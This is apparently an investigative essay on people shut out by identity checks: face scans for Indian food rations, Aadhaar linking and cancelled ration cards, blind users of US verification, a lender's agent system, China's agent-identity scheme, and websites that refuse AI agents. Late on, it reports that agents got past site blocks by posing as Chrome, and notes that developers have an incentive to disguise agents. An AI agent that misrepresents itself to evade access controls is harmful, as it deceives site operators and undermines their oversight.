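The workers try to help. One asked women to wipe off sweat, remove lipstick and stand nearer the door for better light and signal. In BOOM's earlier report, *When a Face Scan Decides Who Eats and Who Keeps Their Job*, another suggested that a woman cover her head with a scarf, as she had in the stored photograph. Anna, a worker in Jharkhand who earns 10,500 rupees a month, spends nearly 1,000 of it taking women to an office 12 kilometres away, where the signal is good enough.

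How often the software wrongly rejects a face is unknown. A researcher who examined the app for BOOM found Google's ML Kit in it. Google replied that ML Kit can't recognise individuals. According to the version of the investigation republished as Pulitzer Center's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food to Pregnant Women Across India* (2026), Google's tool finds a face in the picture, and an undisclosed system identifies the person. The government hasn't said who built that system or whether anyone tested it on pregnant women. In February 2026, the Aadhaar authority's head of engineering acknowledged that some groups still can't fully use face authentication, according to Business Today's *'AI has industrialised deception'* (2026), although he was speaking about Aadhaar in general.

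### What the 52.68% figure means

The most quoted number about this programme is that 52.68% of beneficiaries had received their ration through the face check as of December 2025. That figure can't support Rizwan's conclusion that nearly half had been locked out.

The reported figures don't add up. *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme*, Madhukalya's newspaper report, gave 2.79 crore recipients out of 4.73 crore beneficiaries (a crore is ten million), which is 59%. It also put those who had completed their paperwork at 4.51 crore, or 91.38%, but 4.51 crore is 95% of 4.73 crore. The ministry may have used different totals for different percentages, but neither Madhukalya nor Rizwan explains the gap.

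Even a correct figure would count only people who received food through the face check. Someone missing from it may have failed the scan, but she may also have received food some other way, never completed registration, moved away, or gone to a centre that had no food. Rizwan reports that many centres in Jharkhand had received no supplies for two months. Women still had to come in and be scanned, because workers said the system removed those who stayed away. A woman at such a centre could pass every check and still appear among the people who got nothing. Some women stopped coming when there was nothing to collect. If they then lost their place on the list, the check did exclude them, though not because it failed to recognise their faces.

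We could learn more by counting everyone who received food by any route. The nearest published figure is in IANS's *‘Poshan Tracker’ logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026), which reported that over 55 million of the 89 million people registered had received supplementary nutrition for at least 15 days as of May 2026. But supplementary nutrition includes the hot meals children eat at the centres, so the figure doesn't show how many women missed their packets.

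### Later figures and the ministry's case

The ministry told parliament that the share of active eligible beneficiaries who had completed the identity and face match rose from 70.82% in July 2025 to 97.87% in June 2026 (Kashmir Life, *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir*). That left 932,322 people unmatched, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). Karnataka reported 99.94%, Kerala 90.91% and Arunachal Pradesh 74.99%.

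This progress makes it unlikely that half of all beneficiaries were permanently unable to pass. But the rate is a share of the people still on the list, and the list got shorter. In early August 2025, 36.9 million of 49.1 million eligible beneficiaries had completed the process. In June 2026, 42.8 million of 43.7 million had. The number of unmatched people therefore fell by about 11.3 million, while the number of matched people rose by only 5.9 million. The difference of about 5.4 million is the drop in the number of people on the list.

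There are innocent explanations for much of that. Children grow out of the programme, workers delete duplicate entries, which was one of the aims, and "active" in the later figure may mean a narrower count. But workers also told Rizwan that supervisors wanted their dashboards to show 100% completion, and had told them to remove at least three or four women per centre who kept failing and enrol others who could pass. Shyamla Devi, a worker in Jharkhand, said she was instructed to remove at least four children after their mothers' scans repeatedly failed. She kept feeding them from what she had. Interviews with about 15 workers can't show how common this was. Rizwan's estimate that more than a million women could be affected assumes that one centre in ten resembles a single centre in Bihar, where eight women had been removed, and the one-in-ten figure has no particular basis. Still, because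 deleting people who don't match raises the match rate, that rate is a poor measure of how many people the check has harmed.

The ministry says the system stops duplicate claims and ensures that food reaches the registered person. It also says that face matching works offline, that a woman needs the code only once in her life, and that she can nominate someone to collect for her if she can't come. Since February 2026 the app has also accepted other identity documents from pregnant and nursing women, if a supervisor approves. These measures answer part of the criticism. The offline mode should remove most failures caused by a weak signal at the monthly scan, and a single code is much easier to manage than twelve a year. But Renu got stuck at the single code, and someone who can't get past it is blocked just as she would be by a monthly one.

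Two members of parliament asked how many people had gone without food, or received it late, because of failures in the app, the face match or the codes. The ministry replied with the 97.87% figure and a description of its safeguards. It has published no count of the people refused or the fraud prevented.

### Blind people and American identity checks

In the United States, many people prove their identity to the government by photographing a document and then themselves. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied what this is like for blind and low-vision people. They searched Reddit for posts about benefits and identity checks, read the 1,091 results, and sorted the 219 they kept by theme. They also interviewed blind and low-vision people over Zoom for about an hour each. The paper lists 16 interviewees in most places and 13 in others. Of the 16, 11 were totally blind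 and 14 had used government services.

Interviewees described exactly where the checks broke down. One woman asked the Social Security website for a code, left the page to find it in her email, and came back to a form that had reset and sent her a new code. This happened repeatedly. Another had tried many times to upload a picture of her identity card and could no longer open her benefit letters. A man had worked out a way to photograph his card by holding the phone at elbow height to keep it steady. He then ran the picture through text-recognition or AI software to check that he had the right side.

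Going in person could be worse. At a Social Security office where the terminal's keys had no braille or raised markings, one woman had to bring a friend to read the screen and then say her Social Security number out loud in public. Oommen and Sharma argue that inaccessible checks also weaken security, because people who can't complete them reveal their details to helpers, strangers on assistance apps and anyone within earshot.

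The same kind of check can be easy or impossible depending on how it's built. One participant could use Apple's Face ID without help because sound and vibration guide the user's head into position, but needed a sighted person for the face scan run by ID.me, a company that verifies identities for government agencies. Several participants preferred fingerprints, the check Hembrom and Oram could not pass, so a method that suits a blind 40-year-old may not work for an 88-year-old farmer.

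The study can't show how often blind people fail these checks, because it recruited participants through mailing lists, had no sighted comparison group, and used Reddit complaints, many of which may not have come from blind people. Its summary reports login and authentication failures for every interviewee, but its participant list includes two who reported no challenges and a third with no personal experience of them. The woman who couldn't upload her card lost access to her letters and notifications, which is an exclusion error for the online account. The study doesn't record whether she also lost money.

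### Social Security's phone rule

Many of these people used the telephone instead of the website. In early 2025 the Social Security Administration, which pays American retirement and disability benefits, announced that it would stop verifying identity by phone for many services. People would have to visit an office or use its online portal, which relied on selfie matching and uploaded documents. The agency made the change under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, while cutting staff and closing offices.

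According to Oommen and Sharma, the agency partly reversed itself after objections from disability advocates, lawmakers and AARP, the large lobby group for older Americans. It exempted applications for disability insurance, Supplemental Security Income (a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled) and Medicare from the requirement to appear in person. Oommen and Sharma also cite an estimate from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, that about 8 million older Americans have a medical condition or disability that makes travel difficult.

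The exemption helped people making those applications, but by itself it did not help someone already receiving a benefit who needed to pass a check to change her details. In one unverified post, a Reddit user described making 12 trips to an office over five months, each a 45-minute drive, without managing to change a direct deposit and re-verify an identity. The post shows how a person can be entitled to a benefit and known to the agency but still unable to update their details.

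### Which of these checks agents reuse

Systems for AI agents mostly reuse the checks that run on a person's own phone or computer, such as codes, approval prompts and selfies. None of the designs described earlier requires a fingerprint match against a central database, although a service that already uses Aadhaar could require one before it lets an agent act. The checks will vary by service, and there is no published count of which services use which.

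Problems with lost phone numbers, old photographs and cards that blind people can't photograph should therefore carry over to agents fairly directly. This is an inference from the designs, since nobody has yet measured refusals among agent users. Worn fingerprints should matter less where the check is a phone's own lock, because phones generally accept a PIN instead.

An agent could also help some people pass the check. The man who used AI to check the picture of his card already had some of this help, and an agent with access to a blind woman's inbox could fetch the emailed code before the page reset. The service would then accept the code as proof that she was present, even though only her software was.

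## People who never reach the check

Bonjh Hembrom, the farmer whose worn fingers stopped matching his record, could still scan them. Each attempt went to the Aadhaar authority's database, so somebody with access could have counted his rejections. Other people never reach the check because it requires something they don't have, such as an identity number, a correct link between two databases, a place on a list or an email account they can still open. This exclusion by precondition leaves no failed attempts in the logs.

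A person can fail to reach the check in three main ways. She may never have enrolled in the identity system. She may have enrolled, but nobody linked her number to the benefit, or a clerk linked it wrongly. Or she may have collected the benefit for years until an official took her name off the list.

An invented pension scheme shows how much a log can miss. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to the pension and want it.

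| Stage | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled and want the pension | 1,000 | |
| Have an identity number | 970 | 30 |
| Have the number linked correctly | 930 | 40 |
| Are still on the list | 890 | 40 |
| Pass the fingerprint check | 880 | 10 |

The scheme's software records 880 successes among the 890 people who reached a scanner, a pass rate of 98.9%. But 120 of the 1,000 people got nothing, an exclusion rate of 12%. The scanner's log omits 110 of them because they never reached a scanner, so perfect scanners would help only the other ten.

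### People who never enrolled

Few people on India's ration lists lack an Aadhaar number. A parliamentary committee reported in July 2026 that states had linked Aadhaar numbers to 99.3% of ration beneficiaries and 99.8% of ration cards, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. Everyone with a linked number has enrolled, so at most 0.7% of the roughly 800 million people on the lists, or about 5.6 million, have never done so.

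That percentage leaves out people who aren't on a list because they had no identity number to put on the application. The committee found room for 7.9 million more people under the programme's national ceiling, and it recommended adding eligible households that states had missed. It is unknown how many of those households were missed because they lacked an identity number.

The gap in Uganda was much wider. The country's Senior Citizens' Grant pays people aged 80 and over 25,000 shillings a month, about seven dollars, and applicants had to prove their identity with the national identity card. *Chased Away and Left to Die*, a 2021 report by the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University and two Ugandan groups, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights and Unwanted Witness, estimated that up to a third of Ugandan adults had no card. It also described old people whose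 cards gave the wrong date of birth, which made them appear too young for the grant. Replacing the scanner or card reader would not help an 83-year-old whose card shows her as 74, because the error is in the record behind a genuine card. The two Ugandan groups went to court in 2022 to make the government accept other documents.

Some people never reach an identity check because they are missing from a list that is older than the identity system. India's central government contributes to old-age, widow and disability pensions through its National Social Assistance Programme. It pays 200 rupees a month to most old-age pensioners and 500 to those aged 80 and over. The number of pensioners it funds in each state depends on the 2001 census and poverty rates from 2004–05. *National Social Assistance Programme*, a report that the Indian parliament's Public Accounts Committee presented in December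 2025, concluded that outdated lists of poor households exclude deserving people.

The ministry replied that all three pension schemes had reached "100% saturation" in September 2022. This means that the states had filled the available places, not that everyone who qualified had a pension. The ministry got there partly by lowering the cap in states that had entered fewer pensioners into the central database than their cap allowed, and giving the spare places to states that had entered more. A widow who qualified in a state that was slow to enter its records may therefore have lost her chance of a pension to a widow in another state. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's own table, which shows Uttar Pradesh with 3.4 million old-age pensioners in the database against a cap of 4.7 million.

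Identity checks don't cause most of this. State governments also run their own pension schemes, which cover another 58.6 million people, so some people missing from the central list still get a pension. But every later check starts from that list, so a ministry can link, scan and verify everyone on it without finding the people who were left out.

### People whose number isn't linked

Santoshi Kumari's family had enrolled in Aadhaar, but nobody had linked their numbers to their ration card. Households without a linked number also lost the most when Jharkhand brought in fingerprint checks.

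Seeding a pension requires at least three records to agree: the pension list, the Aadhaar record and the bank account. A woman may be Sita Devi on the pension list, Seeta Devi on her Aadhaar record and Sita Kumari, her name before marriage, on her bank account. She has used all three names honestly, but clerks may differ on whether to accept the mismatch.

If the pension list is missing a pensioner's identity number, the state can't use it to pay her. If a clerk mistyped a digit, the number may be invalid or belong to a stranger. If the number is right but has no bank account linked to it, the payment comes back. If the payment goes to a linked account she has forgotten, the state's records show that she has been paid in full.

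These errors also add up. If each of three links is correct 98% of the time, and the mistakes fall at random, all three are correct for only about 94% of people:

0.98³ ≈ 0.941

The mistakes probably cluster in the same people, such as those with an unusual spelling or no papers. Fewer people then have a problem than if the mistakes were spread evenly, but those who do have several to fix. The Wire reported from Jharkhand's Latehar district in 2017 that linking was hardest on the poorest, old people and people with disabilities. They are also the least able to spend several days visiting the offices that could correct a record.

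Much of this work is surely done, but the national figure of 99.8% may overstate it, because a state can raise its share of linked cards either by linking a card or by cancelling an unlinked one. Jharkhand's chief secretary said in March 2017 that the state would cancel every ration card without a linked Aadhaar number, which would bring its share to 100% without linking anyone.

### What Jharkhand's cancelled cards showed

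Between 2016 and 2018, Jharkhand cancelled many ration cards, saying they belonged to "ghosts", people who existed only on paper and whose grain somebody was stealing. The randomised trial by Muralidharan and his co-authors happened to cover this period. They had drawn their sample from the state's own list of cardholders, so they could check the cancelled cards against the households listed on them.

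About 6% of cards in the ten districts studied disappeared. The state cancelled 213 of the 3,901 cards in the sample, and The Wire reported that only 26 of the cancelled cards were fake. The other 187, or 88%, belonged to real households. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between about 83% and 92%.

This is strong evidence against the claim that most of the cancelled cards belonged to households that didn't exist, but it doesn't quite show that 88% of the cancellations were wrong. The article says these households qualified for subsidised grain, but a household can exist without being entitled to it. A family might have moved to another state, or held two cards, had one cancelled and kept collecting with the other. The article also doesn't say how the researchers identified fake cards. So 88% is better read as an upper limit on the share of wrongful cancellations, which could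 be much lower and still be alarming.

Unlinked cards were more likely to be cancelled than linked ones. This could mean that the state was removing real families whose paperwork was incomplete, or that it was removing people who didn't exist and so couldn't enrol in Aadhaar. The 26 fake cards are better evidence on this question than the correlation is. Jean Drèze, an economist at Ranchi University who had worked on earlier studies of the programme, told The Wire that the finding on cancellations was "very much in line" with what he and others had been seeing. He disagreed with the trial's assessment of the state's short-lived attempt to reconcile the shops' stock.

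The Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits in September 2018, and Jharkhand repeated the linking requirement in February 2019.

### The 29.1 million suspects

The Jharkhand cancellations took place in one state within two years. Across India, states removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025, equal to a third of the 205 million cards now in use. The July 2026 committee treated this as progress in targeting the subsidy. Nobody has published a national count of how many of those 68 million cards belonged to entitled families. The Jharkhand share can't simply be applied to them, because other states removed cards for other reasons and with different amounts of care.

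The committee also reported that officials had identified 29.1 million "suspect" beneficiaries. According to PRS Legislative Research's summary, these include 22 million inactive ration cards, 3.4 million people recorded as dead, 3 million duplicates and 560,000 people over the age of 100.

The total is a count of beneficiaries, but its largest part is a count of 22 million cards, and the average card covers about four people. The categories add up to 29 million only if each card counts as one person. If the summary uses "cards" loosely to mean people, the total is right. If the 22 million really are cards of average size, about 86 million people depend on them, more than a tenth of everyone in the programme.

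Each category of suspect entries can also include innocent people. An inactive card may belong to a family that gave up after several failed scans. A duplicate may be a young woman who appears on both her parents' card and her husband's, and who should lose one entry and keep the other. A person listed as 106 may be 60, with a birth year that a clerk mistyped. The committee recommended verifying these people within a fixed time, which is much better than deleting them without checking. But somebody then has to be at home, or able to travel to an office, before the deadline, and labourers who spend half the year on building sites in another state often can't do either.

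### Recorded as dead

The 3.4 million people recorded as dead are the hardest to check from records alone. Most of these entries are surely right. Old people die, their families don't always tell the ration office, and somebody may go on collecting the grain. But a wrong entry looks the same in the records, because either way the payments stop and the person never appears at a scanner again.

In 2022, Duli Chand, a 102-year-old man from Haryana, India, rode a hired chariot through the town of Rohtak in a mock wedding procession to show that he was alive. His pension had stopped because official records listed him as dead. Newspapers across the country covered the procession. A pensioner with less energy, or without relatives to help, would have got less attention.

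People wrongly recorded as dead usually have to authenticate to prove they are alive, but the system may reject them because of that record. They then need an official who can overrule it, and the official has little reason to hurry because he may be blamed for paying a dead person.

There is no national count of living pensioners whom officials recorded as dead. One famous case shows that this can happen even to someone well known in his village.

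### Adding voter cards

On 30 October 2026 Rajiv Ranjan Singh, the Indian minister responsible for village councils, proposed a new precondition for government schemes. He told a workshop in Delhi that Aadhaar would no longer be their basis, because he said anyone could get a card for anybody in five minutes. He suggested identifying beneficiaries by their biometrics and voter card number. After a backlash he clarified on 6 November that the voter card would be added alongside Aadhaar, according to Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026). It wasn't clear which benefits he meant, and as of 16 November nobody had reported a formal order.

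Much of the alarm came from the timing, because India had been revising its electoral rolls. Governance Now put the number of names removed at about 130 million, many of them belonging to Muslims, women and poor people. The article is openly critical of the proposal and doesn't break down the figure. An accurate revision would also remove many names, since people die, move and register twice, so not all of those removals were wrong. But even if only one in twenty was, that would be 6.5 million people.

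Singh had a point about Aadhaar. The authority's figures have shown more Aadhaar numbers than people in some states, and in 2015 Delhi's total was 128% of its adult population. The authority blames old census figures and migration, but it has also been slow to cancel dead people's numbers. Singh said he aimed to pay real beneficiaries without middlemen.

A scheme that requires two documents excludes anyone who lacks either one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of entitled people have no usable Aadhaar record and 5% aren't on the voter roll. Requiring both would shut out 5% of entitled people if everyone without a usable Aadhaar record is also missing from the voter roll, and up to 6% if the two groups don't fully overlap. Accepting either document would shut out at most 1%. Singh's clarification that Aadhaar would stay made the proposal sound milder, but requiring both documents excludes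 at least as many people as requiring the voter card alone.

Aadhaar is open to every resident, including children, while a voter card is only for adult citizens and is tied to one constituency. A migrant worker can draw rations in any state under the national portability scheme, but he can be registered to vote in only one place. If officials removed him from the roll because he was away when they visited, he could lose both his vote and his benefits. Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016 for the delivery of subsidies and benefits. E.A.S. Sarma, a former secretary in the finance ministry, told Governance Now that the change would violate the Act, though a court would have to decide that.

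### One applicant in nine

For AI agents, the best evidence of exclusion by precondition comes from a lender. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system that checked the identity of people applying for a consumer-credit product in the United States. One agent directs several others that verify the applicant's identity document, fetch a credit record, look up the rules on bank transfers and decide whether the applicant needs further verification. The directing agent then recommends passing the applicant, rejecting them or referring them to a person.

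The case shows what happens when a firm automates the steps around an identity check and one of them is built on an unwarranted assumption. It doesn't show how a service treats a customer's own agent, because the agents here work for the lender and Ruth's would work for her.

Among the people the system accepted, about four in five cases ended the same day. The rest went to a human reviewer and finished within a week. The older process, which was part manual and part automated, typically took two or three days.

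To start, applicants needed both a working mobile number and a working email address, because the product required two-factor authentication over two separate channels. Roughly one applicant in nine had only one of these, usually because they had lost access to an email address they had registered earlier or couldn't remember it. The system stopped them before it checked their credit record or identity documents.

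Of every 900 applicants, about 100 couldn't start. Of the other 800, about 640 got an answer the same day, and 160, or one in five, waited for a reviewer after the agents referred them. So the same-day rate is 80% of the cases the system handled, but about 71% of the people who applied.

The system's main safeguard doesn't protect the 100 either. Guda and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that if the evidence for a decision is incomplete or a control fails, the system sends the case to a human reviewer instead of quietly refusing it. This sensible rule would help someone whose document the software misread. But the proof covers only cases inside the system, so it doesn't apply to a person who can't get past the first screen.

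### Why the lender had no other route

The firm considered letting these applicants through another way and decided against it, for two reasons.

The first was security. Two-factor authentication works because a thief who has taken over one channel still has to take over the other. If the lender sent both codes to the same phone, whoever held the phone would pass. The firm's security rules for a credit product didn't allow this, presumably because someone who opens credit in another person's name leaves that person with the debt.

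The second reason was cost. The firm could have built a separate process for people who had lost their email, perhaps with staff checking documents by hand, but this would have cost more than the product could support. Guda and colleagues don't publish the figures, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

The decision may well have been reasonable for the lender. It gave up whatever it would have earned from one applicant in nine and avoided a process that fraudsters would have targeted. But this calculation leaves out the harm to the applicant. A benefits office can't justify a refusal this way, because it owes Ruth her housing benefit even if serving her is expensive.

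American law barely addresses the applicants the lender turned away. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on specified grounds, which don't include losing an email password. An applicant might once have argued that the rule was unlawful because of its effects, for example if the people who had lost their passwords were disproportionately old. The federal consumer finance regulator removed the effects test from its rules in 2026, although state laws may still allow the argument. Guda and colleagues conclude that no regulation defines what an institution owes to people in this position.

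### How far the one-in-nine figure goes

The figure comes from one deployment at an unnamed firm. Outsiders can't check it because the operating and audit records are confidential. The paper also gives no count of applicants and no dates. The system's builders wrote the paper, and they had no obvious reason to invent a result that makes the system look worse.

Guda and colleagues call the excluded people legitimate applicants, but the system stopped them before it verified who they were. Some may have been the impostors whom the rule exists to stop, with access to a victim's phone number but not the victim's email. A lender usually sees far more forgetful customers than thieves, so most of the excluded people probably were legitimate. Nobody has a right to a loan, so the nearest thing to an exclusion error here is an applicant whom the lender would have approved, and the share of such applicants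 is certainly smaller than one in nine.

The agents' role is also unclear. According to the paper, the agent architecture wasn't to blame, and the product would have required two-factor authentication anyway. If the old manual process also required two channels, the agents changed nothing for these people. If a clerk used to sort out the missing email over the phone, automation removed that option. The paper doesn't report which was true, so the automated system's share could be anything from zero to the full one in nine.

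The firm's auditors were able to catch a different failure because the affected customers had case files to audit. The agents had applied an outdated policy and asked these customers for verification that was no longer required.

The rate for another service could be higher or lower. Claimants of an old-age benefit are probably less likely to have two working channels than people who apply for credit online, who have at least found the website and started the form. But a benefits office could accept a letter to a known address as a second channel. The one-in-nine figure is mainly useful as evidence that a precondition nearly everyone would call ordinary can stop a large share of applicants.

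### China's national agent-identity system

China has built a precondition of this kind at national scale, and its builders have written about whom it may shut out. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a state system that ties an AI agent to a verified person without revealing that person's identity to the services the agent visits. The Ministry of Public Security knows the person's identity but not the agent, while the State Information Center, a government data body, knows only the agent. A legal authority can trace an agent to its owner only by compelling both agencies.

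Binding, which ties the agent to its owner, has two stages. In the first, the person opens the State Information Center's application, which passes her to the ministry's identity service. The service checks her face and runs a liveness test, which is meant to confirm that a living person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. If she passes, the service sends back a confirmation and a reference code that stands for her without naming her. She does this once, however many agents she has.

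Then she installs connector software where her agent runs, on a computer, a phone or her own cloud account, and registers the agent's public key. The State Information Center issues a credential stating that a verified person is responsible for the agent. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. Other services may let it in without one.

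He and colleagues concede that a person whom the face check rejects can't bind an agent, and so can't use whatever the credential gives access to. They call this an equity problem, because face-recognition systems are documented to fail some demographic groups more than others. They can't say what such a person could do about it, since the ministry's service would handle any appeal. The system checks companies against a register of organisations instead, so this risk falls on individuals.

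Someone who can't pass this one check is shut out altogether, as with the single code at the Indian food centres. The services her agent would have visited would have no record of her, only of the agents that reached them.

The harm to a person without a credential depends on how many services require one. If only a few do, she can go elsewhere. Binding an agent is voluntary under current Chinese law, and the system doesn't forbid unbound agents. He et al. expect the pressure to bind to grow as more services require it, and they don't know whether a future law will make it compulsory.

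People can also lose a credential after binding an agent. Authorised government agencies can ask China's State Information Center to block a person's reference code, and services then reject that person's agents at their next call, without anyone in the chain learning the person's name. He and colleagues say it isn't settled which agencies may request a block, whether a block cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, or how a blocked person could appeal. In Jharkhand, by contrast, a family whose card the state had cancelled could at least go to a district office and argue.

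The system was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, but no public report appears to confirm that it did. A separate Chinese effort has started. Organisers announced at a July event in Beijing that they had issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries under a new set of national guidance standards, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). Issuing these codes doesn't show that the system with the face check is running.

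He and colleagues are insiders. The first author founded and runs a company that holds shares in the venture operating the system, and the others work for public institutions involved in it. That makes their concession about the face check more credible, but it means the figures on how the system works in practice will come from people with a stake in it. Their published list of what they hope to report after the launch includes the number of agents and people bound, the number of times authorities traced an agent to its owner, and at least one candid account of something going wrong, but not the number of people the face check turned away.

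## Refusals aimed at the agent, not the person

Even if Ruth has a working phone, correct records and a place on the list, the benefits website may still block her agent. The problem is then the agent software or the way she gave it permission.

The ration record contains only a partial example of a refusal aimed at the agent. In Jharkhand, the scanner stopped a neighbour from collecting an old man's grain, but the neighbour could at least argue with the dealer in person, whereas an AI agent usually gets an error code.

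When an agent is refused this way, someone with good sight loses only the ten minutes it would have saved. Ruth asked the agent because she can't easily read the form, so she may lose the benefit.

### Sites that block automated visitors

Any program that requests a web page sends a line of text naming itself. Chrome sends one name, and the software that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users sends another, ChatGPT-User. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, used these names to test how sites treat agents. They found 4,705 usable sites among the 10,000 most popular domains and requested the same pages from each under 16 names within a minute or two. They counted a refusal only if the site had served every Chrome request they mixed in, which excluded sites that were down or that blocked their connection whatever name they used.

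About 21% of the sites refused ChatGPT-User, and 18% refused Claude-User, the equivalent for Anthropic's assistant. Only 0.5% refused the same software when it called itself Firefox. The rates were higher on several kinds of site that matter a lot to someone like Ruth:

| Type of site | Sites tested | Refused AI agents | Refused a bot with an unfamiliar name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 261 | 26.3% | 11.5% |
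| Health | 66 | 29.3% | 3.0% |
| Finance | 198 | 22.9% | 12.1% |
| Travel | 83 | 36.9% | 18.1% |
| Software and documentation | 1,326 | 11.5% | 3.4% |

A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. In 88% of the refusals of agents like ChatGPT-User, the site's robots.txt didn't forbid the visit, so the agent's developer couldn't have known in advance that it would be refused. Many of these decisions are effectively made by companies that deliver and protect web pages for other organisations. Two of them, Cloudflare and Akamai, serve 49% of the sites and account for 75% of the refusals. A benefits office that buys protection from one of them may not know that the service turns agents away.

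These figures don't measure how many errands fail, because Chen and colleagues read public pages and never logged in or filled in a form. The rates also fell to between 8% and 11% on a sample of less popular sites.

Shops show a similar pattern. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent two kinds of openly automated visitor to the sites of 555 merchants. Neither could read the home page at 105 of them (18.9%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. Some of these failures may not be refusals, since a page can also fail to load.

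### The blockers' reasons

Site owners have decent reasons for refusing agents. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), early agents such as PerplexityBot ignored robots.txt and disguised themselves. Newer agents operate a browser well enough that a site struggles to tell them from its users, and bad actors impersonate users through home internet connections. Advertising is another reason. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that, for sites that newly join it, one large network now blocks agents by default on pages with adverts. Presumably this is because agents don't buy things in response to adverts.

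The most prominent dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet launched that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to interact with the store. Perplexity declined to give its assistant a name that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

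An appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when a customer sends the agent to Amazon, the customer is the one accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the computer-crime laws it had relied on. The court treated the agent as the customer's tool, which is good news for Ruth. But it was deciding whether Perplexity had probably broken those laws, and its ruling doesn't oblige any website to let an agent in.

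A site can also punish the person for using an agent. In 2026, Nikita Bier, head of product at the social network X, threatened to ban any user who experimented with automated access through agents like the popular open-source OpenClaw. Someone who loses an account this way can't get it back by doing the task by hand.

No published count of refusals separates disabled people's agents from everyone else's. Disabled people plausibly need agents more than others do. Lamb (2026) argues in *Native Speakers*, an essay for a foundation that promotes agents, that language models suit blind users because the models work through language, while a screen reader goes through every heading and menu in order and gives each the same weight. A rule that blocks software by name makes no exception for people who use it because they can't see the page. So blind people's agents are probably refused about as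 often as anyone else's, and blind people probably have fewer ways around the refusals.

There is even less evidence about payment systems. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that in March 2026 one large assistant scaled back purchases inside its chat window and returned them to the merchant's own checkout, where the merchant's rules about automated visitors apply.

### Agents without a recognised credential

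Chen and colleagues had labeled their own software as ChatGPT or Claude, as any impostor could, so some of the sites were right to be suspicious. To see how much this mattered, they tried to open 180 pages that had refused their imitation with Anthropic's real fetcher, which sends requests from addresses that Anthropic publishes.

The fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages. Sites blocked only 2%, and the fetcher itself declined to open another 14% because the site's robots.txt or an opt-out disallowed it. So most of the refusals happened because the name was unproven, and Anthropic's real fetcher would have met a refusal rate of at most 18%.

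This moves the problem to people whose agents come from smaller developers. A large company can publish its agents' IP addresses, and sites learn to trust them. A volunteer who builds an open-source agent for blind users can't easily do the same, and Ruth probably didn't choose her agent with this in mind. Web Bot Auth, a proposal for agents to sign their web requests, would let a small developer prove its identity without owning a block of addresses, but each site would still decide which signatures to accept. South foresees a two-tier web in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

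When Chen and colleagues' software identified itself as Chrome, 61% of the refusals it had received under an AI name disappeared. Developers who want their agents to serve customers therefore currently have a reason to lie about what those agents are, and some already don't identify them, as *FP-Agent* (2026) points out. Sites respond by looking for automated behaviour whatever name an agent gives, which also catches agents that identify themselves honestly. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) argues that sites should instead publish rules for agents and block only those that break them.

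### Permissions that are too narrow or have run out

An agent that gets in can still lack permission for the next step. Ruth lets her agent submit her renewal, but the form requires last year's income statement, which is in a part of her record she didn't let it access. The service should then tell the agent what is missing, and the agent should ask Ruth. If she is asleep or in hospital, the request waits until she can answer, and the deadline may pass in the meantime. The same happens when an agent's credentials expire before it finishes a task, which South describes as a common problem for agents that work over days or weeks.

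Limits that look generous, such as the cap on operations that South suggests, can be tight for someone with a poor connection. Suppose a renewal takes eight successful requests and Ruth's credential allows ten, with failed attempts counting towards the cap. If 5% of requests fail at random, the agent runs out about 1% of the time. If 20% fail, it runs out 32% of the time. These numbers are invented, but any cap that counts failed attempts will run out most often where the signal is worst.

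Spending limits can cause a similar problem. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe an agent told to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The page gave a nightly rate and said it included a mandatory charge, but left out the tax, so the agent couldn't tell whether the stay was affordable. In a separate assessment of 330 merchants with online shops, fixed rules could work out the full price at only 18, although for about two-thirds of the merchants they couldn't gather enough evidence to rank the site. An agent with a strict $200 limit has to stop or guess at most of these shops.

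Giving agents wide permissions can avoid these refusals. The American lender described earlier did so at first, because its access-management system could not limit a credential to one agent's task, but its auditors objected to permissions that nobody could justify. The lender then narrowed the permissions, but Guda and colleagues don't report how often the narrower ones stopped a legitimate step.

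### Permission given in words

People instruct agents in ordinary sentences, but the software that checks the agents usually works from lists. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) provides the best measurement so far of what happens when the instructions and the lists don't match.

Under the scheme, a company that offers an agent promises that the agent will follow certain rules, such as emailing only approved recipients, and puts down a deposit. Software records each action the agent takes. If the user thinks the agent broke a rule, an independent verifier applies a fixed test to the records, and a violation triggers a payout from the deposit.

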